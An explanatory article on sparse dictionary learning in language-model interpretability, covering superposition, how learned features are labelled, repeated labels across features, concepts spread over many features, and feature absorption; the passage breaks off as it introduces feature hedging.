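# Feature aliasing in sparse dictionary learning and the risk of reading human concepts into learned features

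## What a learned feature is and how it gets a name

Sparse dictionary learning is a family of methods that break down a neural network's internal activity into a sum of a few features, drawn from a long learned list called the dictionary. A person or a language model then looks at the inputs on which a feature is active and gives it a short name, such as "plural nouns" or "Golden Gate Bridge". People then tend to use the name in place of the feature, in diagrams and in arguments about what the model is doing. The name is a hypothesis, and it can be wrong in ways that are hard to notice.

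### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it holds a list of numbers for every token, called the activation. This list may have 512 entries in a small research model and many thousands in a commercial one. A list of n numbers defines a point in a space with n dimensions. A direction is a fixed arrow in that space, and an activation can extend far along it or hardly at all.

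Interpretation would be easy if each neuron (a single number in the list) had one meaning. Some neurons in image models come close, such as those that respond only to curves, but such neurons seem to be rare in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call a neuron like this polysemantic.

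If single neurons carry no clean meaning, directions might. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a network represents each property of its input as a direction, and that an activation is roughly a weighted sum of those directions:

$$h(x) \approx \sum_j \rho_j(x)\, w_j$$

Here $x$ is the input, $h(x)$ the activation, $w_j$ the direction for property number $j$, and $\rho_j(x)$ a number for how strongly the property is present. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) takes some of its evidence from older work on word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for single words. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result close to the list for "queen". The hypothesis allows a property to be hard to compute. Whether a passage is sarcastic may depend on the words in a very complicated way; the hypothesis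 is only that the network, once it has computed the answer, stores it along a direction.

A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks use such directions to store more features than they have dimensions. Because these directions overlap a little, an active feature makes its neighbours look slightly active too, which is called interference.

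Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in small artificial networks. In one, they trained the network to compress five features of differing importance into two numbers and then reconstruct them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two opposed pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. The network could keep more features when they were rare because rare features seldom occur together and so seldom interfere with each other.

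Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" what carries over to real networks. Four years later, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) still introduces superposition as a proposed explanation of polysemantic neurons, and points out that such neurons can arise without it. For example, if two features are stored along two neurons, one each, and both directions are then rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features even though the directions are still at right angles and don't overlap. Bricken and colleagues give another example, in which a network has a single neuron and the data has four mutually exclusive features. The network's prediction error is lower if the neuron fires for two of the features (about 0.7) than if it fires for one (about 0.8). A polysemantic neuron is therefore weak evidence for superposition.

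### The sparse autoencoder

If a network stores features along overlapping directions, researchers have to estimate those directions from its activations. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a handful of parts. Bricken and colleagues applied it to a one-layer language model, and Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues applied it to somewhat larger models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023).

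An SAE has two halves. In the version of Bricken and colleagues, the encoder turns an activation $x$, a list of $n$ numbers, into a longer list $f$ of $m$ numbers:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)$$

$W_e$ is a table of learned weights with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, $b_e$ and $b_d$ are lists of learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The entry $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ on that token. The decoder then builds an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original activation:

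$$\hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

Column $i$ of the table $W_d$ is the direction of feature $i$, and every column has length 1. Training adjusts the weights and offsets to make the following loss small on average, in this case over 8 billion activations:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sum of the entries of $f$, multiplied by $\lambda$, a constant that the researcher picks. This second term penalizes activity, so training pushes towards solutions in which few features are active at once. Holding the columns at length 1 prevents training from avoiding the penalty by shrinking $f$ and stretching the columns.

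To see what the penalty does, take $n = 2$ and $m = 3$, with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. Shi and colleagues also use this arrangement. Let the encoder use the same three directions, with all offsets at zero. For the activation (2, 0), the encoder's weighted sums are 2, −1 and −1. ReLU turns them into $f$ = (2, 0, 0), and the decoder returns 2 × (1, 0), the original activation. The reconstruction error is zero, so with $\lambda$ = 0.1 the loss of 0.2 comes entirely from the penalty.

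But $f$ = (3, 1, 1) rebuilds (2, 0) equally well, because equal amounts of the three directions cancel. Its loss is higher, at 0.5, so training favours the answer with one active feature. It would favour that answer even if the network had stored 3, 1 and 1, because the SAE's only input is the activation, which would be the same. The penalty also lowers the values slightly. Here the loss is lowest when the first entry is 1.95 rather than the correct 2.

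Later designs obtain sparsity in other ways. *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) describes designs including Top-k versions, which keep only the k largest entries of $f$, and JumpReLU versions, which set every entry below a threshold to zero. Later designs still trade off accurate reconstruction against few active features.

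The loss has no term for words or concepts, or for how the network later uses the activation. Bricken and colleagues counted the second omission as an advantage because it let them use a feature's effect on the output as a separate check.

### How a feature gets its label

Training produces a numbered list of features without names. Feature 3450 in the dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, for example, had a direction and a value on every token, but no name. To name a feature, researchers run a large body of text through the model and the encoder, rank the passages by how strongly they activate the feature, and read the top ones. They look for what these passages share and describe it in a few words, which then appear on the feature's display page as its meaning.

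For feature 3450, the passages were in Arabic, Farsi and Urdu, and the label was "Arabic script". Bricken and colleagues checked the label against the characters in the text, which a computer can identify reliably. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. That share was 25% where the feature was barely active and 98% where its value was above 5.

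Few concepts can be checked so cleanly, and few dictionaries are small enough for a person to read through. The dictionary above had 4,096 features, while *DECODE* (2026) gives 16,384 to 262,144 as the typical range and calls manual inspection infeasible at that scale. Language models now do much of this work. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write short explanations of single neurons. OpenAI released the results for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, an older model, and reported that GPT-4's explanations were worse than human ones.

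Bricken and colleagues adapted the method to features and used Anthropic's model Claude 2 to label them. For each feature, Claude received 49 examples: ten of the strongest, two from each of twelve weaker bands of activity, five random ones, and ten in which the tokens that most activate the feature appeared in other contexts. The prompt also listed the tokens that the feature made most and least likely to come next. Claude had to give a short label without citing particular tokens. In a fresh conversation, it then used the label to predict the feature's activity on new text, and the label was scored on those predictions. Bricken and colleagues included the weaker bands because, they warned, many polysemantic neurons appear to have a single meaning if one reads only their top examples.

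*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, May 2024) applied the approach to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model then in commercial use, with dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token. Feature labels ranged from "Golden Gate Bridge" and "brain sciences" to safety-related ones such as deception. The paper illustrates each feature with passages drawn from the twenty that activated it most.

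One feature in that study shows how much testing a good label can require. The researchers first noticed it when it responded to a variable misspelt as "rihgt" in a short Python program. At that point, either "typo" or "Python typo" would have fitted. They then found that the feature was also active on similar bugs in C and Scheme, but inactive on misspelt English prose. It was active again on code with no misspelling, such as a division by zero. They settled on "code error", but added that they had not shown it to cover every kind of error and suspected that many other features also responded to code errors. Testing 34 million features this way by hand is not feasible.

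### Four things that share a name

The phrase "the Arabic script feature" can refer to four different things. The first is a human concept, writing in Arabic letters, which Unicode (the standard numbering of characters) defines fairly precisely. The second is the label, two words on a web page. The third is the learned feature, entry 3450 of one particular dictionary, which does not quite match the concept. In a random sample, it was inactive on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic "the", and a different feature was active in exactly those places. The fourth is a model variable, a quantity that the network computes with when it handles Arabic and that would exist even if nobody had trained an SAE.

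Papers use the word "feature" inconsistently. Cunningham and colleagues use separate symbols for the unknown "ground truth network features" and the "dictionary features" that training finds, and they hope that each ground truth feature has a close match among the dictionary features. Other papers, such as *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), reserve "feature" for what the model operates on and call the learned entry a "latent". Leask and colleagues define "latent" in much the same way in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). The two Anthropic studies use "feature" for both, although Bricken and colleagues said they were agnostic on whether models really consist of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

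It is also easy to confuse a model variable with a human concept. Elhage and colleagues considered defining features as properties that people can understand, but decided against it because a network that predicts how proteins fold might rely on a chemical structure that no chemist has yet recognised, and that should count as a feature. By contrast, Tang and colleagues' formal statement of the linear representation hypothesis requires every component to correspond to a human-interpretable concept. This assumption is harmless enough for proving theorems, but labelling is supposed to find out whether it is true.

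Even a fitting label can leave unclear what kind of thing a feature tracks. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers discusses the Claude 3 Sonnet feature labelled "sycophancy", which is active when the model flatters. He argues that a system can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, so the feature may track a disposition of the model rather than anything the model represents.

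A good description of a learned feature does little to show whether the feature matches a model variable. Shi and colleagues sort claims about features into six levels. One of the lowest is that some decoder can read a property off the activation, and the fifth is that changing the feature changes behaviour through the expected pathway. They also note that a network may not use a feature even if people can describe it well in words.

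### Aliasing

The term aliasing comes from signal processing. If you measure a 9 Hz cosine wave (nine cycles a second) ten times a second, the readings are 1, 0.81, 0.31, −0.31, −0.81, −1 and so on. A 1 Hz wave gives exactly the same readings. Between measurements, the 9 Hz wave completes nine tenths of a cycle, which brings it to the same point as moving one tenth of a cycle backwards. A cosine has the same values forwards and backwards, so this matches the 1 Hz wave, which moves one tenth of a cycle forwards. It is therefore impossible to tell from the readings alone which wave was measured, and engineers call the two waves aliases of each other.

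With features, the passages that a labeller inspects correspond to the readings. Two features that agree on every inspected passage will get the same description, however much they differ elsewhere. Two descriptions of one feature can also be aliases. For example, "typo" and "code error" both fit the feature's response to the misspelt variable "rihgt", and it took other inputs to tell them apart. The analogy is imperfect because an engineer who knows the highest frequency in a signal knows to sample more than twice per cycle of that frequency, while no comparable rule says how many passages it takes to pin down a feature. A labeller who reads only the top examples also sees the feature only where it is most active, which is like measuring a wave only at its peaks.

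Researchers study parts of the feature aliasing problem under other names, and "feature aliasing" itself is not an established term. Cunningham and colleagues describe a feature that is active mainly on apostrophes, so the obvious label is "apostrophes". This small example contains three forms of the problem.

Many features can get the same label. The apostrophe feature has at least two related features, one for words like "I'll" and "they'll" and one for "don't" and "won't", and a hasty labeller would call all three "apostrophes". *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) calls this descriptive collision.

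A label can also fit the examples someone inspected but not others. Someone who had read the passages that most strongly activate the apostrophe feature, but none containing "don't", would wrongly expect it to respond to every apostrophe. Bills and colleagues noticed that their explanations were "overly broad". Templeton and colleagues also say that many of their features may represent something more specific than the displays show.

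Finally, a label can describe what triggers a feature but not what the feature does. When Cunningham and colleagues removed the apostrophe feature from the model's activations, the prediction that fell most was the letter "s", as in "let's". A label based on this effect would be closer to "an s comes next". GPT-4, which wrote their labels, was given the triggering text but not these effects. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang and colleagues separately test whether a neuron is active on all and only the texts that refer to a concept, and whether it carries the concept causally. Both can hold for the same label. When Templeton and colleagues forced their "code error" feature to a high value on correct code, the model produced an error message. When they forced it strongly negative on faulty code, the model predicted the output the program would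 have given without the bug.

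## How one name comes to cover many features

A hasty labeller could have given all three apostrophe features the same name. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, independent researcher Jordan McCann measured how often careful labellers do this, using a published set of labels written by people for 722 features. The set had only 235 distinct labels, and 593 features (82.1%) shared a label with at least one other. The most common label, "plural nouns", covered 101 features.

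The labels come from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a study of two small open models, Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. The labels average 2.98 words, and 73% have three words or fewer. The most common label is "plural nouns", followed by "plural animate nouns" (36 features) and "promotes singular verbs" (25).

McCann calls a set of features with the same label a collision cluster. A label can be accurate for every feature in its cluster, so this is the reverse of polysemanticity. The features in a cluster can still differ, and the labellers often knew that they did. In an optional notes field, they described various "plural nouns" features as active in "algebra contexts", "scientific contexts" or "multiple languages", but the label omits these details. A report that a model uses "a plural nouns feature" could therefore refer to any of 101 features.

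### How much a label narrows the search

McCann measures the problem in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the number of candidates. Let $N$ be the number of features, $F$ a feature picked at random, $A$ its label, and $n_a$ the number of features with label $a$. The information that a label gives about which feature it names is:

$$I(F;A) = \log_2 N - \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\,\log_2 n_a$$

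The first term is the number of bits needed to identify one feature among $N$. The second is the residual entropy, the average number of bits still needed after you read the label.

Suppose there are eight features, four labeled "plural nouns", two "she", one "dates" and one "Arabic script". Identifying a feature chosen uniformly at random takes $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. Half the time its label is "plural nouns", which leaves four candidates, or 2 bits. A quarter of the time it is "she", which leaves two candidates, or 1 bit. The other two labels each identify a single feature, which leaves 0 bits. The residual entropy is therefore ½ × 2 + ¼ × 1 = 1.25 bits, and the labels provide the other 1.75 bits.

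For the real corpus, identifying a feature takes $\log_2 722 = 9.50$ bits. The labels supply 6.65 bits, or 70%, which leaves a residual entropy of 2.85 bits, equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely features ($2^{2.85} \approx 7.2$). Some loss was unavoidable, because 235 labels can supply at most $\log_2 235 = 7.88$ bits, even if all are equally common. The rest arises because some labels cover many more features than others. "Plural nouns" alone accounts for 0.93 of the 2.85 missing bits.

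McCann also reports a mean of 3.07 features per label, which makes the problem look smaller than it is. That figure is an average over labels, so it gives "plural nouns" no more weight than a label with one feature, and 129 of the 235 labels have only one. Someone who comes across a feature in a diagram is more likely to have come across a member of a large cluster, for the same reason that most students sit in classes larger than their college's average class. The average cluster size from a feature's point of view is:

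$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_a n_a^2$$

In the example with eight features, this is (16 + 4 + 1 + 1)/8 = 2.75, compared with a mean of 2 features per label. In the real corpus, the fifteen largest clusters contribute 20.2, and the smaller ones bring the total to about 22. A randomly chosen feature therefore shares its label with about 21 others on average. The "plural nouns" cluster accounts for much of this, but without it the average size is still about nine. Both averages are higher than the 7.2 above because that figure uses logarithms, which reduce the influence of the largest clusters.

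### How far the corpus inflates the count

Marks and colleagues chose the features in this corpus for their effects on model behavior, so the features are not a random sample. To study how a model makes a verb agree with its subject, they gave each model pairs of sentences that differed in whether the subject was singular or plural. For each feature, they estimated how much the model's preference for one verb form would change if the feature took its value from the other sentence. They kept the features with the largest effects and called the result a circuit. For sentences like "The athlete that the managers like…", the circuit they examined had 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma, including some error terms for what the SAEs failed to reconstruct. They also interpreted 67 Pythia features and 46 Gemma features behind a classifier of professions trained on data where every professor was a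 man and every nurse a woman. The team posted its code under the account name saprmarks, with instructions that describe the annotation file mainly as a way to plot circuits.

The labels reflect this selection. Of the fifteen most common, thirteen mention singular or plural, and the other two are "she" and "he". Anyone who searches a dictionary for features that affect the choice between "is" and "are" will find many related to plurals. The 82.1% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often labels repeat across a whole dictionary, and labels would probably repeat less in a random sample of 722 features.

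The small sample also biases the results in the other direction, by understating how often labels repeat. Each Pythia dictionary has 32,768 entries, but the corpus covers only 277 features from all of them combined. Labels repeat more as people label more features, because the stock of short descriptions grows more slowly than the number of features. McCann grants that the exact numbers are specific to this corpus and argues that the phenomenon is general. That seems right, but the rate of repetition in a full dictionary is unknown.

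McCann says that the "plural nouns" features span 18 layers and argues that features in different layers must be distinct. This argument is also open to doubt. The features are separate dictionary entries, but they may represent the same information. Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream, so later layers can still use what an earlier layer added. If researchers train a dictionary at each of ten successive layers, all ten may have an entry for the same piece of information, and giving those ten features one label would then describe the model fairly. Marks and colleagues found detectors of grammatical number at many depths in both models, which fits this explanation. McCann lists it as a limitation and leaves separating harmless collisions from harmful ones to later work.

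The caption of McCann's table of clusters defines the figure of 18 as the number of distinct combinations of layer and component (such as the residual stream at layer 3), so the number of layers may be smaller. These combinations, or sites, help to show that copying between layers can't be the whole explanation. If 101 features are spread over 18 sites, at least one site must have six or more of them. Ten features labeled "she" are all at one site, as are nine labeled "he" and nine labeled "promotes plural verb forms". Feature splitting, in which several narrow features replace a broad one, could produce groups like these. For these labels, someone who knows both the label and the site would still have to choose among nine or ten features. The result also doesn't depend on pooling two models, since the labels supply 61.8% of the maximum information in Gemma alone and 80.9% in Pythia alone.

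McCann counts two labels as the same only if they are identical strings, which misses synonyms. "Promotes plural verbs" (18 features), "predicts plural verbs" (14) and "promotes plural verb forms" (9) count as three clusters, but most readers would see one cluster of 41. Exact matching also misses overlap, since "plural nouns" also fits the 55 features whose labels specify animate or inanimate plural nouns. But McCann also leaves out the notes, which would separate some features that share a label. Only 70 features have notes, so including them would change little, and the overall result is probably too low because of exact matching.

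The paper reports 470 Gemma features and 277 Pythia features, with one duplicate removed. That leaves 746, but the analysis uses 722, and the paper does not explain the missing 24. Including them would put the share of features with a repeated label between 79% and 86%, depending on their labels, so the gap does not matter much.

McCann expects language models' labels to collide at least as often as these human ones, because the models see fewer examples and write in a narrower style, but did not test this. EleutherAI, a research group that builds open tools for automatic labelling, reported that language models' explanations resemble people's, which supports a similar rate of collision, though not a higher one. Checking for collisions by exact matching would miss cases where a model labels one feature "nouns in the plural form" and the next "plural nouns, often in lists", because the wording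 differs even though the labels don't usefully distinguish the features.

### Scores that compare a feature with its neighbours

Researchers usually grade a label with a detection score, for which a judge reads the label and predicts which texts activate the feature. McCann proves that two features with the same label get the same score if they are active on exactly the same test texts, since the score depends only on the label and the activity. McCann concludes that detection scoring can't show whether a label identifies a feature or merely describes its whole cluster.

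The assumption that two features are active on exactly the same texts is very strong. No label based on those texts could distinguish them, so this is hardly a flaw in the score. A detection score can reveal the problem for features that differ on some texts, which are the more interesting case. For example, a feature might be active only on plural nouns in algebra but be labeled "plural nouns". If the test consists of ten algebra passages with plural nouns and ten passages with none, the judge gets all twenty right. Adding ten recipes full of plural nouns lowers accuracy to 67%, because the judge wrongly predicts activity on all ten. The score therefore depends on whether the test includes texts that fit the label but don't activate the feature.

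McCann acknowledges that the assumption is strong and in practice relies on a weaker one, that features in a cluster tend to be active on similar texts. Otherwise an expert would probably not have given them the same label. This is plausible, but McCann did not measure it, and the notes about algebra and science suggest that some members of the cluster differ quite a lot. The more general criticism doesn't depend on the proof. An ordinary detection score doesn't compare the feature with any other, so a high score doesn't show that the label fits this feature better than its neighbours.

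McCann proposes two remedies. The first, discrimination scoring, includes that comparison. It first records which texts in a reference corpus activate each feature, then finds the $k$ features most similar to the one under test. It uses Jaccard similarity, the number of texts on which both features are active divided by the number on which at least one is. If feature $f$ is active on ten texts, feature $g$ on eight, and both on six, the similarity is 6/12 = 0.5.

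For each similar feature $g$, the procedure then draws $m$ pairs of texts. One text in each pair, $t^+$, activates $f$ but not $g$, and the other, $t^-$, activates $g$ but not $f$. The judge reads the label of $f$ and gives each text a probability, $J$, that $f$ is active on it. The score is the share of pairs that the judge puts in the right order, averaged over the $k$ neighbours:

$$S_{\text{disc}}(f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{g} \Pr\big[\,J(t^+) > J(t^-)\,\big]$$

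If $f$ is the algebra feature and $g$ is active on plural nouns in recipes, a judge given the label "plural nouns" has no reason to prefer one text to the other. McCann expects a score of about 0.5 in such cases. The label "plural nouns in algebra" should score close to 1. With eight neighbours and four pairs for each, the method takes about 32 times as much compute as a detection score.

The formula counts a pair only if the first probability is strictly higher, so a judge that gives both texts the same probability would produce a score of 0 rather than 0.5. Counting ties as half would fix that. A more serious problem is that the score cannot be computed when two features are active on exactly the same texts, as in McCann's proof, because no text activates one and not the other. The score also depends on which features count as neighbours. If they include features from other layers, a label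 could score lower because the model carries the same information forward. McCann did not run the method on any labels.

The second remedy costs almost nothing. It divides a label's detection score by the number of features that have the label:

$$S_{\text{adj}}(f) = \frac{S_{\text{det}}(f)}{n_a}$$

Dividing a label's detection score by the number of features that share the label penalizes repetition, but it is too crude for ranking labels. If 101 features share the label "plural nouns", a score of 0.95 becomes about 0.009. Even if only two features share an accurate label that scores 0.95, each gets 0.475, which is less than the 0.5 that a unique but worthless label would get on a balanced test. The adjusted score also falls whenever someone labels more features and reuses the name, although the feature and its label stay the same. Adding a meaningless word to a label avoids the penalty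 by making the label unique. Discrimination scoring is better because extra words help only if they let the judge tell the features apart.

### When one concept is spread over many features

Conversely, a researcher who starts with a concept and looks for its feature may find that no single feature exists. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AlignSAE*, tried to measure this in GPT-2. They trained the model on biographies of 1,000 invented people and asked it questions about six kinds of fact, such as birth city and employer. They then compared a standard SAE with one trained further to tie each kind of fact to its own reserved feature.

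Their two measures start from the average activity of feature $k$ on questions about concept $c$. Dividing by the total over all features gives the feature's share, $B_{c,k}$. The effective number of features and the top-1 concentration are then:

$$\text{EffFeat}(c) = \exp\Big(-\sum_k B_{c,k}\ln B_{c,k}\Big), \qquad \text{Top1C}(c) = \max_k B_{c,k}$$

If four features have equal shares, the effective number is 4 and the concentration is 0.25. If one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, the effective number and concentration are about 1.2 and 0.97. In the standard SAE, Yang and colleagues found an effective number in the hundreds to thousands for each concept, with a concentration near zero. In the specially trained SAE, the effective number was about one from the middle layers onward.

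The contrast between the two SAEs is probably too large. As written, the formulas cover only the six reserved features, so the effective number for the specially trained SAE could not have exceeded six. The standard SAE's figure must come from a much longer list of features. The measure also counts all activity, including that of features that respond to any question or any person's name, so an effective number of 1,000 for "birth city" doesn't mean that 1,000 features are related to birth cities.

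Yang and colleagues also report the mutual information gap, which is the difference in information between the two features most informative about a concept, divided by the concept's entropy (the most information any feature could give about it). The standard SAE scored 0.000 and the specially trained one 0.173. The score of zero supports the claim that no single feature stood out in the standard SAE, but it doesn't show whether a concept had two equally informative features or none.

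The extra training can also give a feature the right name while other features still carry part of the concept. Yang and colleagues tested a version without the penalty that discourages other features from carrying the same information. The correct reserved feature was still the most active one on 69% of questions with unfamiliar wording. But boosting a reserved feature to make the model answer a different question about the same person worked only 5% of the time, compared with 85% for the full method. They attribute the failure to information leaking into the other features. They also caution that the one-to-one match results from their training and may not reflect how the model organises the facts.

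*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation in Sparse Autoencoders* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework that covers both directions. It treats a concept as the set of inputs to which it applies, and a feature as the set of inputs on which it is active. Naming a feature and finding a concept then both mean matching sets. The framework distinguishes three grades of match. A feature detects a concept if it is active on all of the concept's examples (this is unrelated to detection scores). It separates the concept if it is also inactive on everything else in the data. Approximation, the strictest grade, also counts wrongly included regions outside the data as errors.

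In a simple example with four words, feature 1 is active on "dogs", "cats" and "tables", feature 2 on "dogs" and "cats", and feature 3 on "dogs", "cats" and "run". All three features are active on both "dogs" and "cats", so even all three together can't single out dogs. A search for the concept "dog" would give feature 2 as the closest match, even though the best name for feature 2 is "animals".

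To state this in general, let $\phi(A)$ be the features that are active on every input in a set $A$, and let $\theta(M)$ be the inputs that activate every feature in a set $M$. Zhang and colleagues show that

$$A \subseteq \theta(M) \iff M \subseteq \phi(A)$$

In words, $A$ lies within the inputs that activate all of $M$ exactly when every feature in $M$ is active on all of $A$. For some pairs of sets, both $\phi(A) = M$ and $\theta(M) = A$. The example has four such pairs: all four words with no features, the three nouns with feature 1, "dogs", "cats" and "run" with feature 3, and "dogs" and "cats" with all three features. Ordered from broad to narrow, these pairs form a concept lattice, which contains every distinction that combinations of active features can make but does not contain "dog".

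The framework also gives a geometric reason why a concept may need several features. In an SAE with ReLU, a feature is active on one side of a flat boundary. One boundary is enough if the smallest convex region containing the concept's examples does not touch the smallest convex region containing everything else. A concept surrounded by others needs several boundaries, and therefore several features active together. Zhang and colleagues tested this on artificial two-dimensional data using the F1 score, which is 1 when there are no misses and no false alarms. For a surrounded concept, the best single feature scored 0.405 and a combination of seven scored 0.887. On photographs, the score for tench, a kind of fish, rose from 0.446 with one feature to 0.768 with five.

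How many features a concept spreads across also depends on the type of SAE. Among fifteen image and text categories, thirteen scored best with several features in ReLU dictionaries. But when Zhang and colleagues also considered Top-k dictionaries, twelve of the fifteen got their best overall score from a single Top-k feature. Results from a ReLU dictionary alone are therefore not enough to conclude that the model itself spreads a concept across several features.

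Zhang and colleagues also measured how often naming and finding disagree. On artificial data with overlapping concepts, they found the best feature or combination of features for each concept, then checked which concept best fitted that feature or combination. When the narrowest region available for a concept contained the whole of another concept, the best-fitting concept differed from the original 83% of the time for ReLU and 80% for Top-k. For concepts that lay inside another's region and contained no other concept, the figures were 2.5% and 4.8%.

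They then tested 36 dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B on concepts defined by the letters that begin a token. For each concept, they chose the most selective feature that was active on at least 70% of the concept's tokens. For single letters, this feature closely matched the letter in only 5% of cases. The feature for "b", for instance, was also active on "getBean" and "listBox". Of all the letter sequences they tried, 0.3% mapped to a feature that mapped back to the same sequence. These rates may not carry over to other concepts, because the 70% cutoff is a choice and spelling may be unusually awkward for a language model. But a computer can check exactly which letters begin each token, so vague definitions can't explain the mismatch.

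## How training produces features that only partly match a concept

The training objective causes part of this mismatch. An SAE's loss rewards accurate reconstruction and few active features, and the dictionary that does best on both is often not the one whose features match concepts. Much of the research into why this happens has also used first letters as the example concept.

### Absorption

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for features that detect a token's first letter. They searched Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs trained on the Gemma 2 models. They also trained a linear probe for each letter to find out what the model itself had stored. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a property off the activation along one direction.

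In one dictionary, feature 6510 appeared to detect tokens that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. But it did not activate on the token "short", even though the probe classified that token as starting with S and the model could spell the word. Feature 1085 activated instead, as it did on "SHORT" and other variants of the word.

The missing letter was in feature 1085. Its direction leaned only slightly towards the probe's S direction, about a fifth as much as feature 6510's, but the feature was about five times as strong, so it added a similar amount of S. Setting it to zero hurt the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than setting any other feature to zero. When the researchers removed only the S component from its direction and repeated the test, the effect almost vanished. They use the term absorption for cases where a general feature fails to activate on some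 inputs that have the general property, and more specific features carry that property instead.

A labeller would have trouble noticing that a feature misses some examples of a concept, because display pages show only passages on which the feature is active.

A small example shows why the sparsity penalty favors absorption. Let $s$ and $t$ be perpendicular unit vectors, where $s$ is the direction for "starts with S" and $t$ is the direction for "short". The activation is $s + t$ for "short", since it starts with S, and $s$ for other S-words. If each concept has its own feature, both features activate on "short" with strength 1, so the penalty is $2\lambda$.

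Now suppose the first feature's encoder weights are $s - t$ instead of $s$, and the second feature's direction is $t + s$ instead of $t$. On "short", the first feature's weighted sum is $(s - t)\cdot(s + t) = 1 - 1 = 0$, so that feature is inactive. The second feature has a strength of 1, and its direction supplies both $t$ and $s$. The reconstruction is still perfect, but the penalty falls to $\lambda$. Nothing changes on other S-words.

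Training can also get there gradually. Suppose the first feature's encoder weights are $s - \delta t$ and the second feature's direction is $t + \delta s$, where $\delta$ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The average penalty from the two features is:

$$\lambda\,\big[\,p_{\text{short}}\,(2 - \delta) + p_{\text{other}}\,\big]$$

Here $p_{\text{short}}$ is the share of tokens that are "short", and $p_{\text{other}}$ is the share that are other S-words. Increasing $\delta$ always lowers the penalty and keeps the reconstruction error at zero. This proof assumes the second direction can grow longer than 1. If every direction must have length 1, as in the SAE of Bricken and colleagues, the "short" feature needs a strength of 1.41 under full absorption, which is still less than 2.

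Absorption can also occur without this penalty. Top-k SAEs have no penalty term, but silencing the general feature frees a place among the k active features, which another feature can use to reduce the error elsewhere. Chanin and colleagues produced absorption this way in artificial data. They also produced partial absorption by varying the strength of the general property between inputs. Its feature then stayed on at about a fifth of its normal strength when both properties were present, and switched off if the general property was somewhat weaker than usual. Absorption doesn't require a strict hierarchy either. When the specific property occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the general feature still dropped to 0.67 of its normal strength on inputs with both.

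They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope, and found more of it in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active features. Their count is conservative because it includes a token only if the general features do not activate at all and a single other feature has by far the largest effect. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, also counts partial absorption and cases where absorption is spread across several features.

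Zhang and colleagues applied a similar test to their 36 dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. Absorption rates depended heavily on L0, the average number of features active on a token. In Top-k dictionaries with about 65,000 features and an L0 of 20 to 40, specific features had absorbed 22–32% of the tokens that a probe classified correctly. No Top-k dictionary with an L0 of 160 or more exceeded 2.4%. ReLU dictionaries stayed at or below 7.8%, but those with an L0 below about 50 had little absorption because they lacked proper letter features. The features chosen for a letter covered only 9–70% of its tokens, and no other feature had absorbed the rest.

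The same pair of features can also behave very differently at different values of L0. In one set of Top-k dictionaries, at an L0 of 40, a specific feature was active without the general letter feature on 35% of the letter's tokens. At an L0 of 160, the general feature was active 91% of the time that a specific one was, as a reader of the labels would expect. At 640, the general feature was active on at least half the tokens of about nine different letters. A feature labeled "starts with S" could therefore miss many S tokens, fit its label well, or also be active on many tokens that start with other letters, depending on the L0 the researcher chose before training.

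Some gaps have causes other than absorption. Zhang and colleagues found that the feature for "m" missed Indonesian verbs beginning with "me", and that no other feature had absorbed them. The model encodes the first letter weakly on these words, so the feature's inactivity may match the model better than the label does. Many letter features were also too broad in the same way. They were active on 25–90% of tokens with the letter in second place but not first, compared with 3–27% of tokens with the letter in neither place. "Has the letter near the start" would describe these features better than "starts with the letter", though still not exactly.

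### Hedging

Absorption gets worse as dictionaries grow, but small dictionaries have a different problem. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show that if a dictionary has too few features to give each property its own, training mixes related properties into one direction, which they call hedging.

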